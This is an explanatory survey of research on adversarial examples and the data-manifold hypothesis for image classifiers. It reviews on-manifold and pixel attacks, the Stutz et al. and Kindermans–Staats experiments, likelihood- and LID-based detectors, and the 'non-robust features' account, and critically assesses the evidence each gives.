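An attacker doesn't need a learned generator if some changes that preserve the label are known in advance. For example, rotating or shearing a letter gives another image of the same letter. Stutz and colleagues consider attacks that adjust six numbers: two for translation, two for shear, one for scale and one for rotation. The transformed image T(x; t) is a differentiable function of these numbers, t, so the attacker can take gradient steps as before, but on t instead of the latent code.

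This method treats the set of transformed copies of one image as the manifold, which has at most six dimensions. It doesn't need an encoder, so the only reconstruction error is a slight blur from resampling. On FONTS, where the same transformations generated the data, the copies lie on the true manifold if the transformation parameters stay within their original ranges. On other datasets, the attacker has to judge which ranges preserve the label. For example, a 6 is still a 6 after a small rotation but becomes a 9 after half a turn. The method also misses any variation that the chosen transformations don't cover, such as stroke thickness.

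### The eigenspace attack

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, use both a latent-space attack and a simpler one based on variance. The eigenspace attack starts from the covariance matrix of all training images in one class. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular axes, and the attacker keeps the q axes along which the class varies most. With these as the rows of a matrix A, the altered image is

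$$x' = x + A^{\top}\Delta z, \qquad \|\Delta z\|_2 \le \varepsilon .$$

Gradient steps adjust Δz, and the attacker shrinks it whenever its length exceeds ε. The axes are perpendicular and have unit length, so Δz is as long as the pixel perturbation it produces, and the attack has the same ℓ2 budget as an unconstrained one. The attack starts from the real image, so the image doesn't have to be reconstructed. Xiao and colleagues also run the attack along the axes with the least variance, as a stand-in for off-manifold directions. On ordinarily trained networks, attacks along the axes with the most variance succeeded more often.

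A drawback of this method is that it models the manifold as flat. Xiao and colleagues justify this as a first-order approximation, but tangent directions differ from image to image, while a class has only one covariance matrix. A curved set also spreads over many more straight axes than it has dimensions, like the one-dimensional curve with a participation ratio of 100. The smallest subspace they used for attacks on CIFAR-10 has 500 dimensions, far more than the neighbour-based estimates for the manifold itself. A perturbation can therefore stay inside the subspace and still leave the manifold.

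### Diffusion models

Diffusion models make more realistic images than older generators. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two common ways attackers use diffusion models. The first mixes the model's samples with images perturbed by an attack such as PGD. The second uses a classifier's gradients to steer sampling towards images that the classifier gets wrong.

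Diff-PGD, from *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (2023), uses a pre-trained diffusion model to guide PGD because plain gradient steps pull an image away from the distribution of real images. It keeps the same ℓ∞ limit as ordinary PGD, so it is easier to compare with PGD than most generative attacks are.

DiffAttack is closer to the latent-space attack. Instead of using an encoder, it runs the sampling process in reverse to obtain a latent code for the original image, then optimizes that code (*Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, 2024). According to *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such images on people, the attack preserves the picture's layout by constraining the model's attention maps, which record how parts of the image relate to each other and to the text prompt.

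*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) leaves out the diffusion sampling. Many diffusion models work on images compressed by a VAE, and this attack optimizes the VAE's code directly. This takes less computation but probably weakens the link to the manifold, because the VAE is meant to reconstruct almost any picture, while the omitted diffusion model learns which codes correspond to likely images. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used model of this type, the code for a 512-by-512 image has 16,384 numbers, which gives an attacker far more freedom than the 10 numbers that Stutz and colleagues used.

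### Resizing as a projection

The word "manifold" has an even looser meaning in some work on transfer attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker has the gradients of one network, the surrogate, and hopes that the resulting image will also fool a different network, the victim. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, argue that PGD drifts off the manifold into regions where the decision boundaries of different networks disagree. Their remedy is to apply an operator P to the altered image before the surrogate S sees it:

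$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(S(P(x+\delta)),\,y)\big).$$

They call P a manifold anchoring projector. In most of their experiments, it shrinks the image to 90% of its size and then enlarges it again. They also try other operators, including one that stores each pixel with fewer bits. The table below gives the average success rates on 12 victim networks, with PGD as the base attack and a pixel budget of 0.03. Every row includes their second component, a learned starting point for the perturbation.

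| Operator used as the projector | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 20.04% |
| Learned denoiser (DnCNN) | 21.28% |
| Compact diffusion model (OFA-S) | 25.40% |
| Frequency filter | 25.94% |
| Fewer bits per pixel | 28.56% |
| Shrinking and enlarging | 28.59% |
| Diffusion model (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 32.74% |
| Diffusion model (Tiny-SD) | 33.06% |

The gains in transfer are large but weak evidence for the geometric explanation. Rounding pixel values beats both the learned denoiser and one of the three diffusion models, although it uses no information about what natural images look like. Shrinking and enlarging leaves any smooth image almost unchanged, even a meaningless blur. These operators all remove small or fine-grained changes, so a simpler explanation is that perturbations that survive such processing also transfer better. Random resizing was already a standard way to improve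 transfer, and one of the base attacks that Liu and colleagues build on uses it.

The paper acknowledges that its practical operators need not solve the projection problem it defines. Its algorithm also returns x + δ without applying P a final time, so even a perfect projector would not put the finished image on the manifold.

### How generative constructions fail

An attack that uses an encoder and decoder changes the image even before it perturbs the code. In the three-pixel example, suppose the original image is (0.4, 0.55, 0.45), which is slightly off the plane and scores 0.75. Encoding and decoding it without perturbing the code (ζ = 0) gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.5), which scores 0.5, so reconstruction alone removes a third of the margin.

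Xiao and colleagues calculate this effect for a linear encoder and decoder on Gaussian data. If the variance along a retained axis is λ, and the average variance along the discarded axes is σ², the variance after encoding and decoding is

$$\lambda' = \frac{(\lambda-\sigma^2)^2}{\lambda}.$$

For λ = 4 and σ² = 1 this is 2.25, and along the discarded axes it is zero. The rebuilt images vary less than the originals, so a classifier trained on the originals faces a shifted distribution even without an attacker. The two distributions match only if the data lie exactly in the retained subspace. A fair test would therefore report accuracy on images that were encoded and decoded without an attack. The comparison in Xiao's paper gives accuracy on original and attacked images, but not on these unattacked reconstructions. This omission matters most on CIFAR-10, where the paper's VAE produced blurred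 images.

A decoded image can also lie off the true manifold. On FONTS, one attack by Stutz and colleagues through a learned generator produced an irregular "A" that the real generating process could not have made. They describe most of their on-manifold examples from CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, as not very realistic. A classifier's errors on such images are weak evidence of how it handles real ones.

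Label changes are harder to notice, because the image may look natural. For generators trained on all classes together, Stutz and colleagues cut the latent budget from 0.3 to 0.1 to protect the labels, but some examples still crossed into another class. An automatic evaluation counts each of these as a successful attack, even if the classifier's new answer is correct. Training on them can also do harm, because it teaches the classifier to give the new character the old label.

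The same latent budget can allow different amounts of pixel change. For small changes, the perturbation δ is about Jζ, so its size depends on how much the decoder's output changes with the code. Suppose the decoder in the example were (0.2z₁, 0.1z₂, 0.1z₂), with codes ten times as large. It would produce the same set of images, but a budget of 0.2 could lower the score only from 0.5 to 0.44, and the attack would fail. Xiao and colleagues used latent budgets of 1 on MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet, which they chose by the quality of the generated images. Their pixel budgets on the same datasets were 0.3, 8/255 and 4/255. If the latent-space attack succeeds more often than PGD at these settings, the reason may be a weakness along the manifold or a larger change to the image. To tell which, an experimenter has to measure how much the decoded images change in pixels, or impose a common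 pixel budget, as the eigenspace attack does.

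## What did the experiment that separated the two kinds of attack find?

Stutz and colleagues ran latent-space attacks and unconstrained pixel attacks against the same networks, and tracked how often each attack succeeded as the networks' test error fell. Their experiment, which they presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2019, addressed a dispute. Some researchers had argued that robustness and accuracy are conflicting goals, while others had found that better generalization helps robustness. Stutz and colleagues proposed to measure robustness on the manifold separately, and made four claims:

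1. Unconstrained adversarial examples leave the data manifold.
2. Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold.
3. On-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, and training on them lowers test error.
4. Robustness against unconstrained attacks does not necessarily conflict with generalization.

### Datasets, networks and attacks

FONTS, the dataset with an exactly known manifold, contains the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. Each letter in each font appears in 112 random combinations of translation, shear, scale and rotation (up to a quarter turn either way), making 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels. Six numbers determine the image of a given letter in a given font, so the manifold consists of 10,000 six-dimensional surfaces in the 784-dimensional pixel space, one for each letter in each font.

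For the other three datasets, the experimenters had to learn the manifold with a separate generator for each class.

| Dataset | Content | Training images available | Test images | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FONTS | Letters A to J | 960,000 | 40,000 | Known (also learned, for comparison) |
| EMNIST | Handwritten digits | 240,000 | 40,000 | Learned |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing | 60,000 | 10,000 | Learned |
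| CelebA | Faces, male or female | 182,000 | 20,000 | Learned |

The classifiers were small convolutional networks, which scan an image with learned filters. They had three convolutional layers (four on CelebA) followed by two ordinary layers. Stutz and colleagues varied test error by changing only the amount of training data, using 13 training-set sizes between 250 and 40,000 images. They trained five networks at each size from different random weights, so a full run of one training method on one dataset required 65 networks.

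The pixel attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and ran on 1,000 test images. The latent-space attack could change each number in the code by up to 0.3 and ran on 2,500. The success rate is the share of correctly classified test images that an attack turns into errors. It excludes images the network already gets wrong, because counting them as successful attacks would make the rate rise with test error even if the attacks were no more effective.

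### When an altered image counts as adversarial

An altered image counts as an on-manifold adversarial example only if its original label is still the most probable one under the true data distribution, so some apparent failures don't count.

In *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele give an example with two classes on a line, one entirely at 0 and the other entirely at ε. A point that moves from 0 to ε becomes a member of the other class, so a classifier that changes its answer is right, and the change is not a failure of robustness.

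They used the same reasoning against a well-known argument that accuracy and robustness must conflict. Tsipras and colleagues had described a toy dataset with labels +1 and −1. In a two-coordinate version, the first coordinate equals the label 90% of the time, and the second follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred at 3 for one class and −3 for the other. An attacker who can shift the second coordinate by 6 defeats every accurate classifier. Stutz and colleagues consider an input (−1, 3) with label +1, which the attacker moves to (−1, −3). Under the data distribution, the odds that a point at (−1, −3) has the label −1 are

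$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times e^{18} \approx 590 \text{ million to } 1 .$$

The true label has therefore changed. The more common input (1, 3) gives the same result, because at (1, −3) the odds still favour −1 by about 7 million to 1.

This reply depends on the true label being defined by the data distribution, and Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. For example, someone who judges the class by the first coordinate alone would say that the label of (1, 3) never changed. For photographs, researchers usually let a human viewer decide the label, and a viewer may ignore statistically informative patterns.

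### Pixel attacks leave the manifold

On FONTS, the experimenters held the letter and font fixed and searched for the point on the manifold nearest to each pixel-attacked image. That point was almost always the original image, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the length of the perturbation. This means the attack had left the manifold almost at right angles. They found the same pattern on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where they approximated the manifold with the flat patch through 50 neighbours. On all three datasets, pixel-attacked images were clearly farther from the approximate manifold than test images or on-manifold adversarial examples were.

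However, a random perturbation would also leave almost at right angles, as the CIFAR-10 figures showed earlier. On average, only a fraction k/d of its squared length lies along the manifold. With the 6 tangent directions of FONTS, a calculation that the paper does not include puts the share outside the tangent space at

$$1-\frac{6}{784} \approx 99.2\% .$$

A typical random direction is thus only about 5 degrees from normal to the manifold. Even if an attack put 5% of its squared length into tangent directions, more than six times the random share, its distance to the manifold would still be over 97% of its length. The FONTS result therefore shows that pixel attacks leave the manifold, but not that they favour normal directions. To show such a preference, the experimenters would have needed to compare the attacks with random noise of the same length.

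An attack differs from noise mostly in which of the 778 normal directions it uses. The experiment by Stutz and colleagues gives some indirect evidence for this, since training networks on randomly perturbed images instead of adversarial ones was not effective.

They also give a theoretical argument for right angles. Let g(x) be the expected loss at x, and suppose that g is constant on the part of the manifold near x, as it roughly would be if the network classified everything there confidently and correctly. For any nearby point x′ on the manifold, the mean value theorem gives

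$$0 = g(x')-g(x) = \nabla g(\xi)\cdot(x'-x)$$

for some point ξ on the straight line between x and x′. As x′ moves closer to x, the direction from x to x′ becomes a tangent direction and the gradient at ξ approaches the gradient at x. The gradient at x is therefore at right angles to every tangent direction, and an attacker who follows it leaves the manifold.

The argument fits a well-trained network, but its assumption is strong. If the loss were constant and low on the manifold within reach of x, there would be no on-manifold adversarial examples near x, but the experiment found some. Real attacks also do not follow the gradient exactly. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, and Adam, the optimizer in this experiment, rescales each pixel's step. Both change the direction of the perturbation, so it may not be normal to the manifold even when the gradient is.

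### On-manifold errors fall with test error

Latent-space attacks found errors on all four datasets. On FONTS, the attack using the true manifold moved, turned or stretched the letter. These changes can produce large pixel differences. In one example from *Understanding and Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Stutz, 2022), changing each number in the latent code by at most 0.16 altered at least one pixel by 0.99, almost from black to white. An attack limited to changing each pixel by at most 0.3 could not have made that image.

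The success rate of on-manifold attacks and the test error both fell as the number of training images rose. The link between the two was clearest on FONTS and EMNIST. In the EMNIST plots, the axes for on-manifold success rate and test error both end near 8%, while the axis for the success rate of pixel attacks goes up to 100%.

The paper's explanation is that on-manifold adversarial examples are inputs that the data distribution could produce. That alone doesn't mean the two error rates must fall together, because test error is an average over random images, while the attack searches for the worst image near each one. More training data could also fix two separate weaknesses at once, which would produce much the same plots.

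Stutz and colleagues repeated the experiment with other attacks. The relationship was mostly linear with an ℓ2 version of the main attack, but curved with an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which penalizes large perturbations but sets no fixed limit on them. The success rates differed much more than the shapes of the relationships. On EMNIST, the plot scale for on-manifold success rates ends near 3% for the ℓ2 attack and around 50% to 60% for Carlini and Wagner's, on networks with test errors of only a few per cent. Some of the larger perturbations may have produced badly drawn digits that no longer deserve their label. Even so, a network's test error clearly doesn't determine how often someone can fool it on the manifold, because the two fall together but in a ratio that depends on the attack.

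The relationship between on-manifold robustness and generalization error was weaker on Fashion-MNIST. Stutz attributes this to the generators, whose attacked images were not close enough to real generalization errors. On CelebA, on-manifold robustness still improved with more data, although most of the attacked faces looked unrealistic. Poor generators are a plausible explanation, because on FONTS the relationship appeared with both the true and the learned manifold. But FONTS letters are much simpler than clothes or faces, so the experiment can't rule out a weaker relationship on harder data.

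When the generators were trained on all classes together, some attacks changed an image's true class, but the attacks' success rate still fell as test error fell. The link between success rate and test error therefore also holds under a looser definition of an on-manifold adversarial example.

### On-manifold training improves accuracy

If on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary errors, training on them should improve ordinary accuracy. The experimenters therefore adapted adversarial training to attack the code instead of the pixels:

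$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta);w),\,y\big)\Big].$$

On-manifold adversarial training using the true manifold of FONTS lowered test error substantially, especially with few training images. Part of this gain is expected, because the decoder can redraw each training letter in many new poses. To separate this effect from the benefit of choosing hard poses, the researchers also trained networks on random transformations of the letters.

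With learned generators, the improvement in generalization persisted on FONTS, was smaller but still significant on EMNIST, and faded on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. For EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Stutz recovered the improvement by replacing the generator with adversarially chosen shifts, shears, scalings and rotations. Networks trained this way generalized better than those trained on random transformations of the same kinds, so choosing hard cases helped beyond the effect of the transformations themselves.

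On-manifold training had to preserve the label to be effective. When the generator covered all classes, test error on FONTS and EMNIST was slightly higher than with normal training, because too many altered characters had changed class. Changing the codes at random was also ineffective.

These results support a practical link between on-manifold errors and generalization more directly than the plots of success rates do, because the experimenters manipulated on-manifold errors and observed how generalization changed. They don't settle whether on-manifold errors and generalization errors are the same thing in principle, because training on useful new examples can improve accuracy even if those examples aren't typical of the mistakes a network makes on a test set.

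### Pixel attacks succeed at any test error

Stutz and colleagues found that the success rate of pixel attacks on ordinarily trained networks barely changed as the training set grew and test error fell. This was clearest for the multi-layer perceptron, a network without convolutional layers, where pixel attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time whatever the test error. Two larger convolutional architectures, ResNet-13 and VGG, gave similar results on FONTS and Fashion-MNIST.

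Success rates close to 100% are weak evidence of independence, because an attack that nearly always works will succeed about equally often against good and bad classifiers. A budget of 0.3 is large enough to make this a real concern. On CelebA, however, Stutz also measured the average size of the perturbation needed to fool the network, which is not capped in this way, and reached the same conclusion.

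Another check used transfer attacks, in which the attacker has access only to a separate network. Success rates on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST sometimes fell from 80% or more to 10% or less. Pixel robustness still looked unrelated to test error on FONTS and EMNIST, but with so few successful attacks, the results were noisy and the pattern was less pronounced.

The independence also has an exception: test error and the success of pixel attacks were clearly related in networks that had undergone ordinary adversarial training. The finding therefore applies only within each of the other training methods in the experiment. It doesn't extend to comparisons between methods, because adversarial training changes both accuracy and robustness. The supplement describes regular robustness as "independent of generalization", but the abstract's weaker claim that the two are "not necessarily contradicting goals"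 fits the evidence better.

This limit helps explain why other researchers had reported a trade-off. Su and colleagues, for instance, compared different networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that more accurate networks tended to be less robust. Their networks differed in architecture and training, whereas Stutz and colleagues held both fixed and varied only the data. Both results can be true, because more data need not make a given network less robust, even if the most accurate architecture is also the easiest to fool.

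### The extra data that adversarial training needs

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. Stutz attributes the loss to the difficulty of the task rather than to an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness. An adversarially trained network has to learn to resist seemingly random patterns that lead off the manifold, in addition to learning the classes, so it needs more examples to reach the same accuracy.

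On FONTS, a ResNet-13 with adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many training images to match the accuracy of normal training. The gap in test error between the two kinds of training was larger on FONTS and Fashion-MNIST than on simple digits, where the adversarial patterns may even have helped prevent overfitting.

The factor of 1.5 to 2 comes from small, clean images of letters with unambiguous labels, and it may not hold for photographs. Even with 300 million extra synthetic images, the leading robust model on CIFAR-10 is slightly less accurate than an ordinary network on the same leaderboard. This doesn't refute the claim, since even more data might close the gap, but it suggests that a robust model can need far more than twice the data to match an ordinary network's accuracy.

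For a fixed amount of data, there was still a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. When Stutz combined on-manifold and ordinary adversarial training, test error fell, but so did robustness against pixel attacks. A weaker form of adversarial training, which stops each attack at the first error it finds, also lowered both.

### A later test with exact labels

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, addressed several of these weaknesses with a new synthetic dataset. They drew curves in 60-by-60-pixel images and had a network classify whether each curve crosses itself. A program can compute the answer from the curve's coordinates, so they could attack the code that generates the curve and then recompute the true label instead of assuming it had stayed the same.

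The researchers trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million curves, and it reached 98.75% accuracy on 98,304 test images. They then attacked it in latent space with nine budgets, from 0.01875 to 4.8, and the most damaging one reduced accuracy to 94.8%. A pixel attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, barely visible to a person, reduced accuracy to 12.86%.

The reported result is the worst over a wide range of latent budgets, so the gap can't be due to a latent budget that was too small. In fact, larger changes to the code did less damage. They altered the true label more often, but also tended to produce curves that were easier to classify.

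Kindermans and Staats criticize the earlier experiment for assuming that each class has its own separate manifold. This assumption often fails even on handwritten digits, where some 1s and 7s look identical. It also removes the true boundary between classes from the code space, so one can't tell how close an error is to that boundary. The code space for curves does contain the boundary, because a small change to the code can pull a loop apart until the curve no longer crosses itself.

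The researchers estimated each image's distance from the class boundary by finding the smallest latent attack that changed its true label. About 53% of the network's ordinary mistakes were within 0.01875 of the boundary, compared with 6% of all test images, so most mistakes were on hard cases, such as images that crossed the boundary so slightly that a person could miss it. Images that fooled the network under pixel attack were no closer to the boundary than typical images. On-manifold adversarial errors were closer to it than typical images but farther away than ordinary mistakes. They resemble generalization errors much more than pixel-attack errors do, but they aren't a random sample of generalization errors.

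In another test, Kindermans and Staats made the pixel-attacked images part of the training distribution by adding random noise to the training images. The noise had a typical length of 4.8, or 32 times the attack's budget, and thickened the manifold in every direction. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. They also split the attack on this noise-trained network into a part along the original manifold and a part leaving it, and found that the off-manifold part caused most of the attack's effect. This is more direct evidence than the near-right angles on FONTS that off-manifold directions matter, though it comes from a network trained to resist noise.

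A network trained without noise on 120 by 120 pixel images reached 99.59% test accuracy and kept 98.62% under the most effective latent-space attack. But it was more vulnerable to pixel attacks than the network trained on the smaller images.

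## Do attacks on natural images leave the manifold, or do they use real features?

For FONTS and the self-crossing curves, the researchers built the manifold and could compare attacked images with it. Nobody has such a manifold for photographs, so the evidence is less direct. Some researchers have measured how unusual attacked photographs are and concluded that they lie off the manifold. Others have trained new networks on attacked images and found that the perturbations contain information about real classes, which is hard to explain if attacks only exploit directions in which real images never vary.

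### Likelihood under a generative model

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, proposed that attacks move images into regions where training data are so rare that a classifier has had no chance to learn the right answer. They tested this with PixelCNN, a generative network that assigns a probability to every image. It predicts the pixel values one at a time, row by row, each from the values before it, and the image's probability is the product of these predictions:

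$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{d} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

This number is tiny for any image, so researchers usually report −log₂ p(x) divided by d, in bits per dimension. A higher value means a less likely image. Clean CIFAR-10 test images average 3.0. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a rise of 0.1 bits per dimension means the image is 2^307 times less likely.

The test for a new image works as follows:

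1. Train PixelCNN on clean images only.
2. Compute the probability of the new image and of each of the N training images.
3. Count the training images that are no more probable than the new one. Call this number T.
4. Compute the p-value, (T + 1)/(N + 1).

If the new image comes from the training distribution, every rank is equally likely, so the p-values of many such images should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The p-values were spread almost evenly for clean test images but not for images attacked with a budget of 8/255, even though PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier. The difference was smaller, but still clear, for attacks designed to find the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, such as Carlini and Wagner's.

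Song and colleagues then tried to reverse the attacks with a defence called PixelDefend. It goes through the image in order and replaces each pixel value with the most probable value under PixelCNN, within 16 brightness steps of the original. On an ordinary ResNet, this raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 0% to 46%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. Moving the images back towards the training distribution removed many of the errors, which suggests that leaving the distribution had caused those errors.

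### Why likelihood is a weak test

Low likelihood isn't enough to cause an error, because random noise also makes images very unlikely but rarely fools the classifier. In the same paper, 175 of the 10,000 clean test images scored above 4.5 bits per dimension, compared with 9,874 after random changes of up to eight brightness steps per value. The ResNet still classified 87.3% of the noisy images correctly.

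Much of the noise result follows from how the score works. Bits per dimension is the average number of bits needed to store each value in an image using PixelCNN's predictions. The noise adds a random integer from −8 to 8 to each value. All 17 integers are equally likely, so recording one takes log₂ 17, or about 4.1, bits. Apart from the effect of trimming values at black or white, no model can average fewer bits per value on these images, so they must score well above clean ones. The score detects fine-grained irregularity, which need not be the same as distance from the set of natural images.

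High likelihood doesn't prove that an image is on the manifold either. In a 3,072-dimensional normal distribution, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 55 standard deviations away. The centre would easily pass the rank test even though it doesn't resemble any sample. Song and colleagues note a related problem with their defence, which would turn every input into the single most probable image if its budget were too large.

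They also show that test accuracy is a poor guide to how a classifier treats noisy images. They describe a modified ResNet that answers at random whenever an image scores 4.5 bits per dimension or more. It would classify about 90.6% of clean test images correctly, but only 11.0% of noisy ones. They conclude that ordinary networks resist noise because of something in their design, not because the data require it.

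The defence itself did not survive an attack aimed at it. Song's group had argued that such an attack would be difficult, because gradients vanish on the way back through PixelCNN's long chain of predictions. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, avoided the problem with an approximation. A purifier g changes an image only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x and its derivative is roughly the identity. The attacker runs the real purifier forwards, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies that gradient to the original:

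$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)} .$$

With a budget of 0.031, this reduced the accuracy of a defended CIFAR-10 classifier from 95% to 9%. The classifier made these errors on images that PixelDefend had already moved back towards the training distribution, so moving an image to a likelier region does not by itself ensure that it is classified correctly.

Athalye and colleagues found a more direct counterexample on MNIST while testing Defense-GAN, a defence that replaces each input with the closest image a GAN can generate. The GAN could generate images that were close to real digits but misclassified. A perfect search for the closest image would leave these adversarial examples unchanged, but the defence's actual search is imperfect, so it alters even these. A separate attack on the whole system succeeded only 45% of the time.

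### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, looked at dimension instead of likelihood. An attack can change all d coordinates, so they expected the region around an attacked image to have many more dimensions than the manifold. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from a single point. If F(r) is the share of the data within distance r of the point, then

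$$\mathrm{LID}=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)} .$$

On an evenly filled k-dimensional manifold, F(r) grows as r^k and the LID is k. Ma's group estimated each image's LID by maximum likelihood, using the distances to its 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a batch of only 100 normal images. The "local" neighbourhood therefore included a fifth or more of the batch. They measured these distances between the network's activations, the numbers that a layer computes, and got one estimate per layer. A simple classifier then used these estimates to detect attacks.

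They reported the detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random attacked image above a random unattacked one. Guessing gives 50%. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, the AUC was 99.2% on MNIST, 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, the fast gradient method was harder to detect, with an AUC of 82.4%, but a detector based on density reached only 64.9%. A detector trained only on the fast gradient method also detected the other attacks, with AUCs from 82.3% to 93.3%.

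The unattacked images included some with random noise as large as the attack. This makes the test harder than PixelDefend's, but the results for the noisy images undermine the geometric interpretation. Nearly all of a random perturbation is normal to the manifold, so a measure of departure from the manifold should give noisy images high scores, yet at the final layer they scored almost the same as clean images. On CIFAR-10, attacked images began to stand out only in the fully connected layers near the end of the network, and stood out clearly only in the final one. The detector therefore detects how a network responds to an attack, and gives little evidence about where the image lies in pixel space.

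Athalye's group found that LID also misses adversarial examples that the network misclassifies with high confidence, even when the attacker doesn't know about the detector. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, also reported limits when they varied the attack's confidence, and found LID ineffective for examples made on a different network. A plausible reason for the high-confidence failures is that these images produce nearly the same final activations as real members of the wrong class. Ma's group had tried to defeat their own detector by adding LID to the attack's objective, and that attack failed at least 95.7% of the time, but this now seems to reflect a weakness of the attack they chose.

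Researchers still build detectors on the same principle. For example, *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) flags inputs whose activations lie far from those of normal samples, after adjusting for how much activations normally vary in each direction. Such a detector can be useful, but it relies on the network's own representation, so its results have the same limitation when used as evidence about the manifold.

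### Attacks along high-variance and low-variance axes

The eigenspace attack of Xiao and colleagues is evidence against the view that attacks work by leaving the manifold. It changes an image only along chosen principal axes of the image's class. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against a Wide-ResNet with standard training and 92.14% clean accuracy.

| Directions open to the attacker | Accuracy under attack |
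|---|---|
| 500 axes with the most variance | 12% |
| 500 axes with the least variance | 22% |
| All 3,072 | 5.27% |

Xiao's group treats the first row as on-manifold and the second as off-manifold, and concludes that on-manifold attacks are stronger. The low-variance axes are a reasonable approximation of off-manifold directions, since the data hardly vary along them. The 500 high-variance axes approximate the manifold much less well, because they span a subspace that also contains many directions normal to it. If the manifold has 26 dimensions, a random direction in that subspace has on average at most about 5% of its squared length along the manifold. For photographs, the high-variance axes also tend to be broad patterns of light and dark, while the low-variance axes are fine-grained. The results in the table may therefore reflect the difference between coarse and fine perturbations more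 than the difference between on-manifold and off-manifold ones.

The difference between the two rows is also small compared with the accuracy lost in both. Attacks along the low-variance axes alone reduced accuracy by 70 percentage points. The experiment does show that a network can also be vulnerable along directions in which the data vary more.

The paper's main claim, that high-variance attacks are stronger, is harder to assess for an adversarially trained network. For attacks along 1,000 axes, the paper reports accuracy of 58.74% against "bottom" attacks and 66.43% against "top" ones, which would make the low-variance attacks stronger. This is likely a slip in wording, because the same sentence has just listed the subspaces in the opposite order. Even if the labels are swapped, both figures are hard to reconcile with the network's reported accuracy of 73.22% under an unrestricted attack.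 With the same budget, an attacker who can use every direction should do at least as well as one who can use only some, so neither restricted figure should be below 73.22%. Either the budgets differed or the unrestricted attack was poorly optimized, so the comparison can't support a conclusion in either direction.

Xiao's group also ran adversarial training within these subspaces. On CIFAR-10, training against attacks along the 100 highest-variance axes gave the best test accuracy, 96.17%, while training along low-variance axes never beat ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, training along high-variance axes only matched ordinary training. These results partly agree with what Stutz and colleagues found for on-manifold training.

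A theoretical result in the same paper seems to favour the off-manifold view. It models each class as a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and proves that an unconstrained attack concentrates on the axes with the least variance. But the loss in this proof measures how improbable an input is, and not whether a classifier gets it wrong. The best perturbation is proportional to

$$(\Lambda\Sigma - I)^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

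where Λ is a constant that depends on the budget. This pushes an input further from the mean of its own class, even if it is already on the side away from the decision boundary. The result therefore explains why an attack on likelihood would leave the manifold, but says less about attacks on classification.

### Training on relabelled attacks

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks exploit patterns that really do predict the class. They define a feature as any function φ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of yφ(x) is above zero. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the budget:

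$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,\varphi(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

A useful feature that fails this second test is called non-robust. A cat's ears are a robust feature, while a faint texture that is more common in cat photographs might be a non-robust one. Ordinary training rewards any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not a person can see it.

Their main experiment tests whether the perturbations contain such features:

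1. Take a training image x of class y, such as a dog, and choose a target class t, such as cat.
2. Perturb x within a small budget until an ordinary network classifies it as t. To a person it still looks like a dog.
3. Label the perturbed image t and add it to a new training set.
4. Train a new network from scratch on this set, in the ordinary way.
5. Test the new network on the original, unperturbed test images with their correct labels.

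Nearly every label in the new set looks wrong to a person. Yet with randomly chosen targets, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. If the perturbations were meaningless, the network should have learned nothing useful about real cats.

A perturbation might slightly strengthen visible features of the target class, and the paper acknowledges that such leakage can account for a small amount of the test accuracy with random targets. A second version guards against this by letting the original class determine the target, so that every dog image has the target "horse", for example. A network that learned the visible features would then call real dogs horses and get almost every test image wrong. The network trained on this version still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet.

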